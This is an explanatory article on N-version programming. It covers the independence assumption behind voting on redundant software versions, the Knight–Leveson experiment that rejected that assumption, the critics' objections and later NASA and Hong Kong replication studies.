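# N-version programming and the limits of software design diversity

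## What is N-version programming, and why was it expected to work?

N-version programming is a technique for making software more reliable. Several teams separately write the same program from one written specification, and the resulting N versions run side by side on the same inputs. A voter, built in software or hardware, compares the results and passes on the answer that most of the versions gave. Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis described the method under this name at a conference in Toulouse in 1978, and engineers have since used forms of it in airliners, railway signaling and nuclear plants. It is one case of design diversity, the practice of building a system's redundant parts to different designs so that they do not share the same faults. Engineers have argued since the 1980s about how much protection the extra versions give.

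### Voting in hardware, and why copies of a program fail together

The idea came from hardware. Electronic parts fail unpredictably, so a designer can install three copies of a part, and if one fails, the other two outvote it and the machine keeps working. In *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, Lyons and Vanderkulk applied two-out-of-three voting to small units of a computer's circuitry and estimated the benefit by simulating component failures on an IBM 704. NASA later described the scheme as popular in its guidance on spacecraft computers.

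Triplication has limits even in hardware. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, point out that voting does not improve a system whose components are too unreliable, and that the added components can make the whole less reliable. The parts must also tend to fail at different times. Parts that wear out usually do, but a design mistake is present in every copy and can make them fail together. They mention an aircraft that crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

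A fault is a defect in a program, and a failure is a wrong result when the program runs. Software does not wear out, so all its faults are design mistakes. A program that fails on a particular input will normally fail on it every time until somebody removes the fault. Three copies of the program will therefore produce the same wrong answer on that input, and the voter will accept it.

The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost in this way on 4 June 1996. The rocket measured its attitude and movement with two inertial reference units, one active and one on standby, which had identical hardware and software. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the trouble began about 37 seconds into the flight, when the software tried to convert a 64-bit number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The software came almost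 unchanged from Ariane 4, which gained horizontal speed more slowly, and on Ariane 5 the number was too large. The code did not protect that conversion, and the specification required the unit's processor to shut down after any such error. The main computer could not switch to the standby unit, which had shut down for the same reason in the previous 72-millisecond data cycle. The main computer then treated diagnostic data from the active unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits. The rocket veered, broke up and exploded.

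The calculation that failed served no purpose after lift-off. It was part of a routine that aligned the units on the ground, and an old Ariane 4 requirement kept it running for about 40 seconds of flight. The hardware in both units was working when they shut down. The Board traced the shutdown rule to a culture in the Ariane program that addressed only random hardware failures. The rule makes sense for a random failure because the other unit is very probably still working.

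Running identical copies of a program sometimes helps, because many software failures depend on the temporary state of the machine, such as what else is running on it, and two computers slightly out of step will not be in the same state. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) cites operating records of Tandem computers, which ran two loosely coupled copies of their software and tolerated 82 percent of software-caused failures. Identical copies do not protect against a fault like Ariane's, which the flight path triggered in both units.

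### The 1978 proposal

If copies of a program share its faults, the obvious remedy is to run different programs. Powell, Arlat and colleagues, in *Tolerance of Design Faults*, trace the use of dissimilar computations to detect errors back to Dionysius Lardner's 19th-century writing on Charles Babbage's mechanical calculating machines. Babbage recommended using two computers, by which he meant two people. Powell and colleagues credit the modern techniques to work in the 1970s by Elmendorf, Randell, Avizienis and Chen.

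An N-version project starts from a common specification, which must state what the program has to do, the points at which the system will compare the versions, and the data it will compare there. The teams then work without contact, except that when one team finds a mistake in the specification, the managers have to send a correction to all of them. Managers may let the teams choose their own methods and rely on natural variation between people, or they may impose differences, for instance by assigning each team a different programming language.

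The finished versions run in parallel on identical inputs, and a voter takes the majority result as correct. The results cannot always be required to match exactly, because two correct programs may do their arithmetic in a different order and produce slightly different numbers. Knight and Leveson say this problem troubled an earlier three-version experiment at the Research Triangle Institute. The specification is also a weak point, because an error in it reaches every team. Some researchers responded by having two specifications written in formal languages and checking mathematically that they agreed before anyone wrote code.

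Recovery blocks, an alternative technique from the same decade, run one version at a time and switch to another only when its result fails a built-in acceptance test.

How a system should respond when its versions disagree depends on how many versions it has and what it controls. With three versions, it can mask an error and continue service by using the result that at least two of them agree on (2-out-of-3 voting). With two, it can detect a disagreement but cannot tell which version is wrong, so it needs a safe state to fall back on. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control signals and points around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the programs' results differed. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the wing slats and flaps. If their outputs differed by more than a set threshold, the system disconnected itself after a delay, and backup procedures allowed the crew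 to fly on and land.

A comparing pair is dangerous only when both programs are wrong together. In that respect it behaves like a 1-out-of-2 system, which works if at least one of its two channels works. Channels are the parallel parts of a redundant system, each able to perform the safety function alone. The standard example is a nuclear reactor with two shutdown channels, either of which can stop the reactor. The drawback of a comparing pair is that an error in either program can halt the service. A train can stop at a red signal, but an aircraft in flight cannot switch off its controls, so a comparing pair suits an aircraft only where something else can take over.

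### The terms that engineers use for software reliability

To estimate how much a second or third version should help, we need a way to quantify a program's failures. Littlewood and colleagues provide the terms for this. A demand is one input, or one sequence of inputs, to which the system must respond correctly. For a reactor protection system, a demand might be all the temperatures, pressures and flow rates that the sensors report while an emergency develops. The demand profile is the probability distribution of the demands that the system meets in use. A program's failure set is the set of demands on which it gives an unacceptable result.

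The probability of failure on demand, or pfd, is the chance that the system fails on a demand drawn at random from the demand profile. It equals the sum of the probabilities of all the demands in the failure set. Suppose a program fails on just three demands, which have probabilities 0.0005, 0.0003 and 0.0002. Its pfd is 0.001, or one failure in a thousand demands on average. In practice nobody knows the failure set in such detail, so engineers estimate the pfd by running the program on realistic demands and counting failures.

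A program that always does the same thing with the same input can still have a probability of failure on demand (pfd), because nobody can predict which demand will come next. A pfd therefore describes a program in a particular environment. The same program, unchanged, can have a different pfd where different demands are common.

"Independent" has two meanings in this literature. Teams work independently when they do not communicate. Versions fail independently when one version's failure on a random demand does not change the chance that another fails on it. This means that P(A | B) = P(A), where A and B are the events that the two versions fail, and it follows that P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B). Using separate teams does not guarantee that their versions will fail independently.

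### The independence arithmetic and the hopes built on it

If two versions each have a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 0.001 and their failures are independent, the chance that both fail on the same demand is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. A 1-out-of-2 system built from them would be a thousand times more reliable than either version.

With 2-out-of-3 voting, the system fails when at least two versions fail. The chance that a particular pair fails while the third version works is 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.999, and there are three such pairs. Adding the one-in-a-billion chance that all three fail gives 0.000002998, or about three failures in a million demands. If each version has a pfd of p, the system's pfd is 3p² − 2p³. The table applies the same calculation to versions of different quality, assuming independence and, for the voted system, a voter that never fails.

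| Failures per million demands: one version alone | 1-out-of-2 system | 2-out-of-3 voting |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 250,000 | 500,000 |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 28,000 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 298 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 3 |

Majority voting gives no benefit when each version fails half the time, and its advantage grows as the versions become more reliable. Knight and Leveson's rule of thumb is that the system's probability of failure scales roughly as the Nth power of a single version's. That exponent is correct for a system that fails only when every version fails. A majority-voting system with three versions fails when any two of them fail, so its probability of failure scales roughly as the square.

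On the same assumptions, a pair that halts on disagreement would halt on about 2,000 demands in every million, whereas the triple would give a correct answer on all but three, even though the pair looks three times safer. Those three include demands on which two versions fail with different wrong answers, so the voter finds no majority. Some supporters of the method objected to calling this a failure. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that a system that produces no output when one is required has failed, and that otherwise any program could be made perfectly reliable by aborting on every run.

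These numbers were attractive partly because high reliability is hard to demonstrate by testing. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that 99 percent confidence in a pfd of 0.001 or better requires about 4,600 consecutive failure-free demands, and that a pfd of 0.0001 requires 46,000. By the same reasoning, a pfd of one in a million would require about 4.6 million. If the versions failed independently, engineers could instead test two versions on 4,600 demands each, multiply the two pfds, and claim about one in a million for the pair with only slightly less confidence.

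Supporters also expected testing to become cheaper. Working out the correct answer to every test case is difficult and expensive for much real-time software. With two versions, a tester could run very many cases automatically, treat matching outputs as correct, and examine only the cases where the outputs differed. This works as long as the two versions seldom give the same wrong answer, which comparison cannot detect.

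The other main hope was that each version could be less reliable than a single program would have to be. By the figures in the table, three versions that each fail once in a hundred demands would together be more reliable than a single version that fails once in a thousand. The money saved on checking each version might then pay for writing several. Avizienis proposed combining versions that had not gone through verification and validation, the usual checks before release, and wrote that "we may be able to decrease cost while increasing reliability." Knight and Leveson report that a 1984 article by Avizienis and John Kelly also suggested that elaborate development procedures would become unnecessary and that projects could buy software by mail order from hobbyist programmers.

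This reasoning depends on what one assumes about the versions. Torres-Pomales (2000), in the NASA tutorial *Software Fault Tolerance*, states the general assumption that software built differently should fail differently. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, distinguishes two forms of it. The weaker is that separate teams will tend to make different mistakes, which makes coincident failures (failures of two or more versions on the same demand) less likely. The stronger is that the versions fail independently, so their failure probabilities can be multiplied. Avizienis called it the "fundamental conjecture" of the method that independent programming efforts would give a low probability of similar errors in two or more versions. He put no figure on "low," and Knight and Leveson complained that this left the conjecture untestable.

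The one-in-a-million figure depends on the stronger assumption, that the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson doubted this from the start, because people solving a hard problem tend to make mistakes in the same places, such as the treatment of boundary conditions, even when they work separately. They chose to test failure independence because it is precise enough for an experiment to contradict, and their experiment in the mid-1980s did contradict it.

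## Do independently written programs fail independently?

Before John Knight, at the University of Virginia, and Nancy Leveson, at the University of California, Irvine, ran their experiment, others had found reasons to doubt that independently written programs fail independently. Kelly and Avizienis had reported 21 related faults in a multi-version study of their own, and J. R. Taylor had reported common faults in about half of Europe's practical redundant software systems. Neither finding came from a study designed to test failure independence, so they could not settle the question. Two other experiments had assumed independence and counted matching outputs as correct. Knight and Leveson made a statistical test of independence the main goal of their experiment and designed the rest of it around that test.

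### The launch interceptor problem

Each programmer had to write a Pascal procedure for a hypothetical anti-missile system. The procedure takes a set of parameters and up to 100 radar echoes, represented as points in a plane, and decides whether to unlock the launch of an interceptor.

The program first evaluates 15 "launch interceptor conditions," most of them small problems in geometry. One condition holds if two consecutive points lie farther apart than a given length, and another if three consecutive points will not fit inside a circle of a given radius. Others concern the angle that three points form, the area of a triangle, or the number of quadrants in which a run of points falls. The program then combines the conditions in pairs. For each pair, an input matrix specifies whether both conditions must hold, one is enough, or the pair is irrelevant. A further 15 inputs mark which conditions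 matter. The program permits a launch only if every pair involving a condition that matters comes out true.

The problem came from an aerospace company, and the Research Triangle Institute had already used it in a three-version experiment. The institute had found ambiguities in the specification, so Knight and Leveson rewrote it, which lowered the risk that the specification itself would cause common faults.

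### Writing and testing the 27 versions

Twenty-seven students in graduate and senior-level computer science classes, nine at Virginia and 18 at Irvine, each wrote one version. They had to use Pascal and a specified compiler, but Knight and Leveson did not prescribe a development method. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. They could consult any reference books, because two companies might also consult the same textbook. They sent questions about the specification by email so that nobody could accidentally give hints in conversation.

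Most of the students (21) had worked as programmers for less than a year outside their degrees, and two had done so for more than five years. On average, the students spent about five hours reading the specification, 16 hours designing and writing the program, and 27 hours debugging it.

Each student received 15 sample inputs with the correct outputs for debugging. The finished program then had to pass an acceptance test of 200 randomly generated cases. Each program faced a different set of 200, because a shared set would have tended to remove the same faults from all the versions. A program that fails once in 100 cases has about a 13 percent chance of passing 200 of them, while one that fails once in 1,000 has about an 82 percent chance. The faults that remained were therefore mostly ones that few inputs trigger.

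Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on the same one million randomly generated test cases, using 15 computers between May and September 1984. In their reply to critics, they explain that the generator followed what people at Boeing considered a realistic pattern of use. Each case represented an unusual radar event. If one occurred every ten minutes, a million would amount to about 20 years of operation.

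Knight and Leveson checked every version's answers against those of a 28th program, which they called the gold program. The Research Triangle Institute had written it in Fortran and run several million test cases on it. Knight and Leveson had it rewritten in Pascal and reviewed it line by line. It could still have contained a fault, but six of the student versions agreed with it on all million cases, so at least six versions would have shared any mistake it made on those cases, and the experiment would have undercounted common failures.

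A version failed on a case if any of its 241 outputs differed from the gold program's, or if it stopped with an error such as taking the square root of a negative number. The outputs were a 15-by-15 table of combined conditions, a list of 15 values and the launch decision. Only the launch decision would matter to a real missile system. The others were intermediate results that the specification required. Under this strict definition, two versions could fail on the same case through errors in different outputs.

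### How often the versions failed together

The versions were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 gave correct results on more than 99.9 percent of the cases. The worst failed on 9,656 cases, just under 1 percent. The average probability of failure was about 0.0007. Most of the 21 students who estimated the reliability of their own programs had expected worse, and their median estimate was 95 percent.

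Failures were rare but clustered. Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight versions failed together on two of those. The published counts add up to 18,962 failures across all the versions, and 3,756 of them, about one in five, happened on a case where at least one other version also failed.

Some coincidence is to be expected even from versions that fail independently. If you throw enough darts at a board, two will sometimes land in the same place. The question is whether 1,255 is more than chance would produce, and Knight and Leveson answered it with a short calculation. It begins with the measured failure probability of each version, p1 to p27. If the versions fail independently, the probability that none of them fails on a given case is the product of their chances of success:

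P0 = (1 − p1)(1 − p2) … (1 − p27)

To get the probability that exactly one version fails, take that product, replace one version's chance of success with its chance of failure, and add up the results for all 27 versions:

P1 = P0 × p1/(1 − p1) + P0 × p2/(1 − p2) + … + P0 × p27/(1 − p27)

Whatever probability is left over belongs to the cases on which two or more versions fail:

Pmore = 1 − P0 − P1

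The measured failure rates give a P0 of about 0.98117 and a P1 of about 0.01871, so Pmore is about 0.000127. If the versions had failed independently, they would have failed together on about 127 of the million cases, roughly a tenth of the number observed. *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a Shape of Code blog post that recalculates the result, gets the same figure.

If the cases are random draws, the number of coincident cases, K, follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a long series of tosses of a heavily weighted coin. Over n cases its mean is n × Pmore, about 127 here, and its standard deviation is the square root of n × Pmore × (1 − Pmore), about 11. With so many cases the distribution is close to a normal curve, so Knight and Leveson could measure how far the observation lay from the prediction in standard deviations:

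z = (K − n × Pmore) / √(n × Pmore × (1 − Pmore))

Knight and Leveson obtained z = 100.51, far above the 2.33 needed to reject the hypothesis of independence with 99 percent confidence. Shape of Code notes that the normal approximation is unreliable for probabilities close to zero, but that the gap is too wide for a more exact method to change the result. The calculation uses each version's own failure rate, so it does not assume that the versions are equally reliable.

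The mismatch grows with the number of versions involved. The table compares the published counts with the number of cases expected if versions with the same failure rates failed independently.

| Versions failing on the same case | Cases observed | Cases expected under independence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 551 | 126 |
| 3 | 343 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 242 | less than 0.01 |
| 5 | 73 | less than 0.01 |
| 6 | 32 | less than 0.01 |
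| 7 | 12 | less than 0.01 |
| 8 | 2 | less than 0.01 |

Assuming independence underestimates the number of cases in which two versions failed together by a factor of about four. It predicts less than half a case in a million in which three or more fail together, but there were 704. These larger groups are more worrying for a voting system, because a majority of its versions can then be wrong at once.

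### Common failures between the two universities

In Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis, every common fault involved versions from both universities, although the two groups worked on opposite sides of the country. The common failures therefore cannot be explained simply by students at one university sharing teachers and courses.

They published the number of joint failures for each pair of one Virginia version and one Irvine version. Of the 162 pairs, 36 failed together at least once. The table gives six of the pairs, with the number of joint failures expected from each version's total if the versions failed independently.

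| Virginia version (total failures) | Irvine version (total failures) | Joint failures expected | Joint failures observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (323) | 20 (936) | 0.3 | 323 |
| 7 (71) | 14 (1,368) | 0.1 | 71 |
| 8 (323) | 25 (97) | 0.03 | 94 |
| 3 (2,297) | 22 (9,656) | 22 | 52 |
| 6 (1,149) | 22 (9,656) | 11 | 15 |
| 3 (2,297) | 24 (260) | 0.6 | 0 |

Version 8 never failed unless version 20 failed too. A 1-out-of-2 system built from these two would have failed on the same 323 cases as version 8 alone. Versions 7 and 14 had the same relationship. Other pairs failed together about as often as independence predicts. Versions 6 and 22 failed together 15 times against an expected 11, and versions 3 and 24 never failed together.

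The benefit of a second version thus depended heavily on which version it was, and a project that commissions two programs would not know in advance which kind of pair it would get. Many of the strongest overlaps were between versions that failed a few hundred times or fewer, so the worst version, version 22, was not the main cause of the overlap. It failed so often that it accounts for about 90 of the 127 coincident failures expected by chance.

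### The faults behind the failures

The statistical test used only the programs' behavior. When two programs in a working system fail on the same input, the cause doesn't matter. To find the causes, the researchers traced the failures to the program text and found 45 faults, which they corrected so that each correction could be switched on or off. If a programmer had made the same mistake in two similar launch conditions, they counted it as two faults.

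The number of faults in a version was a poor predictor of how often it failed. Version 26 had seven faults, the most of any, and failed 883 times, while version 22 had three faults and failed 9,656 times.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. The rest each occurred in a single version, and many were simple mistakes. One programmer wrote a function that never set its return value along one path, so it returned whatever was in that memory location. The result was acceptable on some calls and wrong on others, and the fault caused 607 failures. Another programmer used a wrong index when passing the coordinates of three points to a function, so the second point received the first point's y-coordinate. Knight and Leveson were surprised that such a basic mistake, in a program that uses arrays constantly, caused only 1,297 failures in a million cases.

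The shared faults were subtler. Four of the 27 programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This works in exact arithmetic, because the cosine always decreases as an angle grows from 0 to 180 degrees. But the specification required every comparison to use only the first six digits, and near 180 degrees the cosine hardly changes with the angle. Suppose a program compares an angle of 3.14109 radians with a limit of 3.14139 radians, both just short of 180 degrees. The angles differ in the fourth decimal place, but their cosines both round to −1.00000, so the program treats the angles as equal and can give the wrong answer.

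This fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each version that contained it, but it made more than one version fail on the same case only eight times. The mistake was the same, but rounding presumably made different programs fail on different borderline inputs. Two teams can therefore share a misunderstanding without their programs often failing together.

Another shared fault involved checking whether three points lie on a straight line, which parts of the problem require. One way to check is to measure the angle at one of the points. The points are in line if the angle is zero, meaning the other two points lie in the same direction, or 180 degrees, meaning the first point lies between them. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This caused one version to fail 231 times and another 37 times, because the fault interacted differently with the rest of each program. Whenever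 the second version failed, the first version failed as well.

Knight and Leveson attributed the cosine fault to a poor understanding of numerical analysis and the straight-line fault to a poor understanding of geometry. They believed none of the shared faults came from an ambiguity or gap in the specification.

Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) studied the same faults more fully in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*. They found that in some cases the programmers had made equivalent logical errors, and took this as a sign that parts of the problem were simply harder than others. In other cases the errors were apparently different, yet the versions still failed together far more often than would be expected by chance. Knight and Leveson write that some of these faults were in totally unrelated parts of the programs, which puzzled them at first. They concluded that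 what matters is the function each program computes along the path a particular input takes through it, so comparing the faulty statements is not enough. For example, a radar track with three points in a straight line could cause an error in a circle calculation in one program and an angle calculation in another. Both programs would fail on that track, even though the two faults look unrelated.

*Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (Knight, 1987) describes how Knight and Paul Ammann mapped the inputs that triggered several faults in these same programs. They held all the inputs fixed except two, varied those two over a fine grid, and marked the points where the program gave a wrong answer. These points formed solid patches, with the program failing at every grid point inside the boundary. The patches differed enormously in size. One was mapped with a grid spacing of 0.2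 and another with a spacing of 0.000001, on a radar plane that ran from −40 to 40 in each direction. A tester could try many inputs close to the smaller patch without landing in it. Two versions fail together wherever their patches overlap, whether or not the underlying faults are similar.

This analysis led Brilliant and colleagues to doubt that minor changes in the development environment would much reduce correlated failures. Prokop, in a NASA paper on how aerospace software misbehaves, quotes them as listing the "use of different programming languages" among the changes that would not have a major impact. The researchers inferred this from the kind of faults they found. The experiment did not test it directly, since all 27 students wrote in Pascal. A programmer who forgets that three points can form an angle of 180 degrees will probably forget it in any language, whereas a different compiler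 might catch a function that never receives a value. The faults a change of language is most likely to prevent may therefore be the ones that voting would have masked anyway.

The finding that half of the faults were shared covers only the faults left after debugging and the acceptance test. Programmers may make many similar mistakes, or they may make mostly individual ones that the compiler and ordinary testing remove more easily than shared misconceptions. Knight and Leveson raised both possibilities but could not decide between them, because they had no record of the faults the students had already fixed. The difference matters for a voting system because, if shared faults are the ones that survive testing, more testing makes each version better but leaves a larger proportion of its remaining failures in common with the others.

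### What the authors concluded

Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they had set. For that problem, they rejected a model based on independent errors at the 99 percent confidence level. They wrote that the result might or might not extend to other programs, and that others would have to collect similar data before anyone could generalize.

They also noted that their versions ran from 327 to 1,004 lines, whereas real-time systems can contain millions, and that many faults in large systems arise in the connections between components. Their result therefore applies to duplicating small pieces of a large system. They considered this the more realistic use of the method, since few projects could afford to write all their software two or three times. On their reliance on students, they noted that the participant with the most experience of real-time programming, who had worked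 at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and Oak Ridge, wrote a version that shared several faults with other programs. Avizienis and some of his former students later objected to the experiment's methods, including its use of a class project.

Knight and Leveson argued that an N-version system may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that N-version programming fails to work or that nobody should use it. Redundancy still helped in their data. By their later figures, groups of three versions failed at an average rate of 0.00004, against 0.0007 for single versions. They suggested that a project might reach the reliability it needs by using more versions, provided that it predicts the gain with a model that allows for coincident errors.

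In an author's manuscript of the paper, they recommend deferring the use of N-version programming in life-critical systems until further evidence is available. The wording they quote from the journal version limits this advice to cases where the reliability analysis assumed that the versions fail independently and so multiplied their failure probabilities together.

Knight and Leveson also questioned leaving diversity to chance. Hardware designers do not expect separately produced designs to be free of common weaknesses, so they analyze how redundant parts could fail together and change the designs to prevent this or make it less likely. Knight and Leveson suggested that software might need an equivalent technique, and warned that it would not be simple.

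## Was the Knight–Leveson experiment a fair test, and did others agree?

Most of the criticism came from Avizienis, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and three of his former students, Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. In papers and a dissertation in the late 1980s, they claimed that Knight and Leveson had not practiced N-version programming properly, and that better-run experiments gave different results. Knight and Leveson answered around 1990 in a reply that quotes the critics and responds to each criticism.

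### The critics' objections

Avizienis objected mainly to the development process. He regarded N-version programming as a rigorous method, with rules for keeping teams apart and documenting their communications, and wrote that the experiment had measured only a "casual programming process." He conjectured that his own method would have eliminated most of the faults before acceptance. Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed his published definition of the method and the procedure of two earlier UCLA experiments. The students had used development methods, but chose their own, and the rules on communication were the same as UCLA's. Nobody had tested Avizienis's conjecture by developing one application under both processes and comparing the numbers of correlated failures, so his objection was a reasonable hypothesis but not a reason to discard the result.

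Avizienis and Lyu also objected to the programmers. Knight and Leveson's students had each worked alone on a class project lasting one academic quarter, while UCLA's had worked in pairs, on a full-time salary, for 12 weeks in the summer. Knight and Leveson answered that both groups were students, and said they saw no reason why pay or two extra weeks would make people less likely to make similar mistakes. They suspected that professionals might even make more similar mistakes, because student work is more haphazard. Their only evidence was one case in which the failures of an experienced programmer's version correlated with those of a beginner's, which is too little to settle the matter. The doubt about using students remains, but it applies equally to the UCLA experiments.

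The critics called the problem too small to leave much room for diversity. Its specification was six pages long, compared with 64 for UCLA's flight control program, and one version needed only 327 lines. Knight and Leveson pointed out that a medium-sized program has 50,000 to 100,000 lines, so UCLA's 1,288-line Pascal version was also small. They had kept their specification short by leaving out everything about how to solve the problem. UCLA's specification contained algorithms, variables and data structures, and the UCLA researchers themselves had concluded that they had overspecified part of it. I think this answers the objection about diversity well. The critics were right that the problem was small, but Knight and Leveson had already conceded that their result might not extend to larger programs.

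Bishop later identified a more specific weakness in the choice of problem. The launch program combines many conditions with OR operations. An OR is true if any of its inputs is true, so a mistake in one input affects the result only when all the others are false. Two programs with unrelated mistakes may therefore fail on the same cases. Bishop reports an analysis in which this effect alone could make coincident failures ten to a hundred times as common as independence predicts, which includes the tenfold excess in the experiment. He calls the problem something of a worst case for this effect.

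Joseph thought that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and Kelly argued that related faults occur in versions that have not been systematically tested. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had already tested their own programs. They said the 200 cases only checked that each program was good enough to study before its author became unavailable, and that a much longer test would have removed the faults the experiment was meant to examine. They also doubted that testing removes shared faults, since test designers are likely to overlook the same things as programmers. Timothy Shimeall and Leveson had studied eight versions of another program and found that extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures.

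An early experiment on a reactor shutdown program, cited by Bishop, gave similar evidence. Three teams working in three languages made 104 faults, 12 of which came from the specification. After acceptance testing, 18 faults remained, and 10 of those came from the specification. Testing had removed most of the ordinary coding mistakes but few of the specification faults, which are the kind most likely to affect several teams.

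Joseph objected that randomly generated test cases are unacceptable for life-critical systems. Knight and Leveson answered that the million cases simulated the program's working life and did not test its fitness for use. A stronger objection would have been that the generator gave difficult cases too much weight. Nobody can tell without rerunning the programs whether a different demand profile would make the coincident failures consistent with independence. The critics quoted in Knight and Leveson's reply did not propose a different profile.

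Critics said that comparing whole sets of outputs was an extreme way to vote. Knight and Leveson repeated the vote on each output separately and got identical results.

### What the other experiments found

Kelly and Avizienis ran their experiment at UCLA in 1983. Programmers wrote 18 versions from three specifications, one in ordinary English, one in a design notation and one in a formal language called OBJ. The versions averaged a 27 percent failure rate over 100 inputs, and groups of three that voted on the output averaged 20 percent. Knight and Leveson acknowledge that the inputs may have been deliberately difficult. Nobody tested whether these versions failed independently, and the small gain from voting is weak evidence either way. If three independent versions each failed 27 percent of the time, at least two would still fail together about 18 percent of the time.

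The Project on Diverse Software (1986) is relevant to the complaint about students because it used experienced programmers. Teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a program for a simple reactor protection system. According to Bishop, who worked on the project, the researchers found no design mistakes by the teams when they compared the finished programs, and every fault came from a gap or ambiguity in the requirements. Five faults affected only one version, because the programmers had interpreted the text differently, and two affected two versions. Experience and good quality control seem to have helped, though the program was simple and three versions give only three pairs to compare.

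In a follow-up, the researchers put individual faults back into the programs and measured how often each pair of faults caused failures on the same input. Some pairs coincided far more often than independence predicts and others far less, by margins well beyond what chance would explain. Some pairs never coincided because they affected an output that could only be 0 or 1, and one program erred only by giving 1 while the other erred only by giving 0, so one of them was always right.

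The six-language study by Avizienis, Lyu and Werner Schütz was the critics' main counterexample. Six teams each used a different programming language to write an automatic landing program for an aircraft. The researchers found 93 faults, 82 before acceptance and 11 afterwards, and only two pairs were identical. Bishop traces the identical pairs to illegible text in the specification and to a team that did not act on a correction. Avizienis and Lyu presented the result as different from Knight and Leveson's. But they published fault counts without failure rates, and two programs can fail together without sharing an identical fault. Knight and Leveson also found no sign that Avizienis and Lyu had tested for independence.

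The largest early follow-up was a NASA study that began in 1985. *Development of N-version software samples for an experiment in software fault tolerance* describes how 20 teams of two, at four American universities, wrote versions from a common specification. The program estimates a vehicle's acceleration from eight sensors mounted on the four sloping faces of a half-octahedron, and it must detect and ignore failed sensors. After a separate certification test, the researchers ran the programs on 920,746 inputs. In *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues (1991) estimated the benefit of combining versions under a model of dependent failures and compared it with the benefit expected if failures were independent. Their data contradicted independence, as Knight and Leveson's had. Kelly, one of the critics,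 was a coauthor.

Walker and Caglayan (1991) reported in *Software Reliability Experiments Data Analysis and Investigation* that, for the same programs, two or more versions failed on 21,545 inputs and eight versions failed at once on six inputs. They tested the versions pair by pair and traced the failures to the programmers' misconceptions. In 14 pairs with correlated failures, the two teams had made related mistakes. For example, the program looks for a bad sensor by checking whether each of the six pairs of faces gives consistent readings. Five versions from three universities mishandled the case in which four pairs disagreed. In another 17 pairs, unrelated mistakes caused failures on the same inputs. Walker and Caglayan concluded that dividing the work among universities was not enough to reduce shared mistakes much. Bishop notes that this problem offers little scope for the OR effect,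 so that effect cannot be the only reason versions fail together.

By Walker and Caglayan's counts, two programs, one written at UCLA and the other at Illinois, produced more than 95 percent of the NASA failures. They failed together on more than 20,000 inputs, compared with about 2,400 if their failures had been independent. The two teams had made one mistake in common, leaving an output unset after the program declared the whole system failed. But this mistake never made both programs fail on the same input, so nearly all the overlap must have come from different mistakes.

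Seventeen years after the NASA teams started, 34 teams of four undergraduates at the Chinese University of Hong Kong wrote the same program in C, from a corrected specification. Cai, Lyu and Vouk ran the versions on 100,000 random inputs for *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*. Thirty versions never failed, and the other four contained six faults. Two versions failed together on only 57 inputs, and one of the two was always version 34, whose programmers had hard-coded answers for a particular test case instead of computing them.

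Cai and colleagues took this as support for N-version programming, but they did not test whether the versions failed independently. Their published counts allow a rough check:

| Pair of versions | Joint failures expected under independence | Joint failures observed |
|---|---|---|
| 22 and 29 | 17 | 0 |
| 22 and 34 | 8 | 25 |
| 29 and 34 | 37 | 32 |

The expected total is about 62, close to the observed 57, so a test on the total would not reject independence. But two of the pairs depart from independence in opposite directions, and the departures roughly cancel in the total. Versions 22 and 34 failed together three times as often as predicted, while versions 22 and 29 never failed together. Version 29 failed only in exceptional states of the system, such as those with many sensors out of action, and version 22 failed almost only in ordinary ones.

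### Why some experiments found few common faults

Part of the disagreement is about whether to count shared faults or joint failures. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability*, which appears to describe the NASA programs at an earlier stage of testing, lists 61 distinct faults, of which fewer than 12 percent were positively correlated. Most of the similar faults were trivial and easy to detect. By that measure the NASA versions also had few common faults, yet their failures contradicted independence. A single shared or overlapping fault can cause thousands of joint failures if common inputs trigger it.

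How researchers look for faults also matters, because comparing the versions' outputs cannot reveal a mistake that every version makes. In a rerun of the Project on Diverse Software, researchers found a common fault in programs they had believed perfect. The acceptance test had missed it because the test was wrong. Knight and Leveson thought this weakness was especially serious in the six-language study. Its specification fixed the intermediate values that the programs had to compute, so that a voter could compare them during the run, and this pushed the teams toward the same design.

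Better specifications do seem to reduce shared faults. According to Bishop, teams in the NASA study asked an average of 150 questions each about the specification. In a later flight control experiment by Lyu and Yutao He, the average was 11. Lyu and He used a stricter version of Avizienis's method and much more extensive acceptance testing. Seven of their 12 versions had no known faults after the first round of acceptance tests, and 11 had none after the second. This supports the critics' claim that a careful process produces better programs. It cannot show that the process makes failures independent, because two versions cannot fail together when only one is faulty.

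### Dependence and the average benefit

Voting can still help when failures are dependent, as it did with Knight and Leveson's versions. The table compares failures per million inputs, averaged over every possible group of three versions, with the rate expected if the same versions failed independently. The figures for the last three experiments are calculated from the published failure counts.

| Experiment | One version | Three versions voting | Three versions voting, if independent |
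|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly and Avizienis (1983) | 270,000 | 200,000 | about 180,000 |
| Knight and Leveson | 702 | 37 | about 1 |
| NASA study | 5,319 | 411 | about 50 |
| Hong Kong study | 1,391 | 3 | about 3 |

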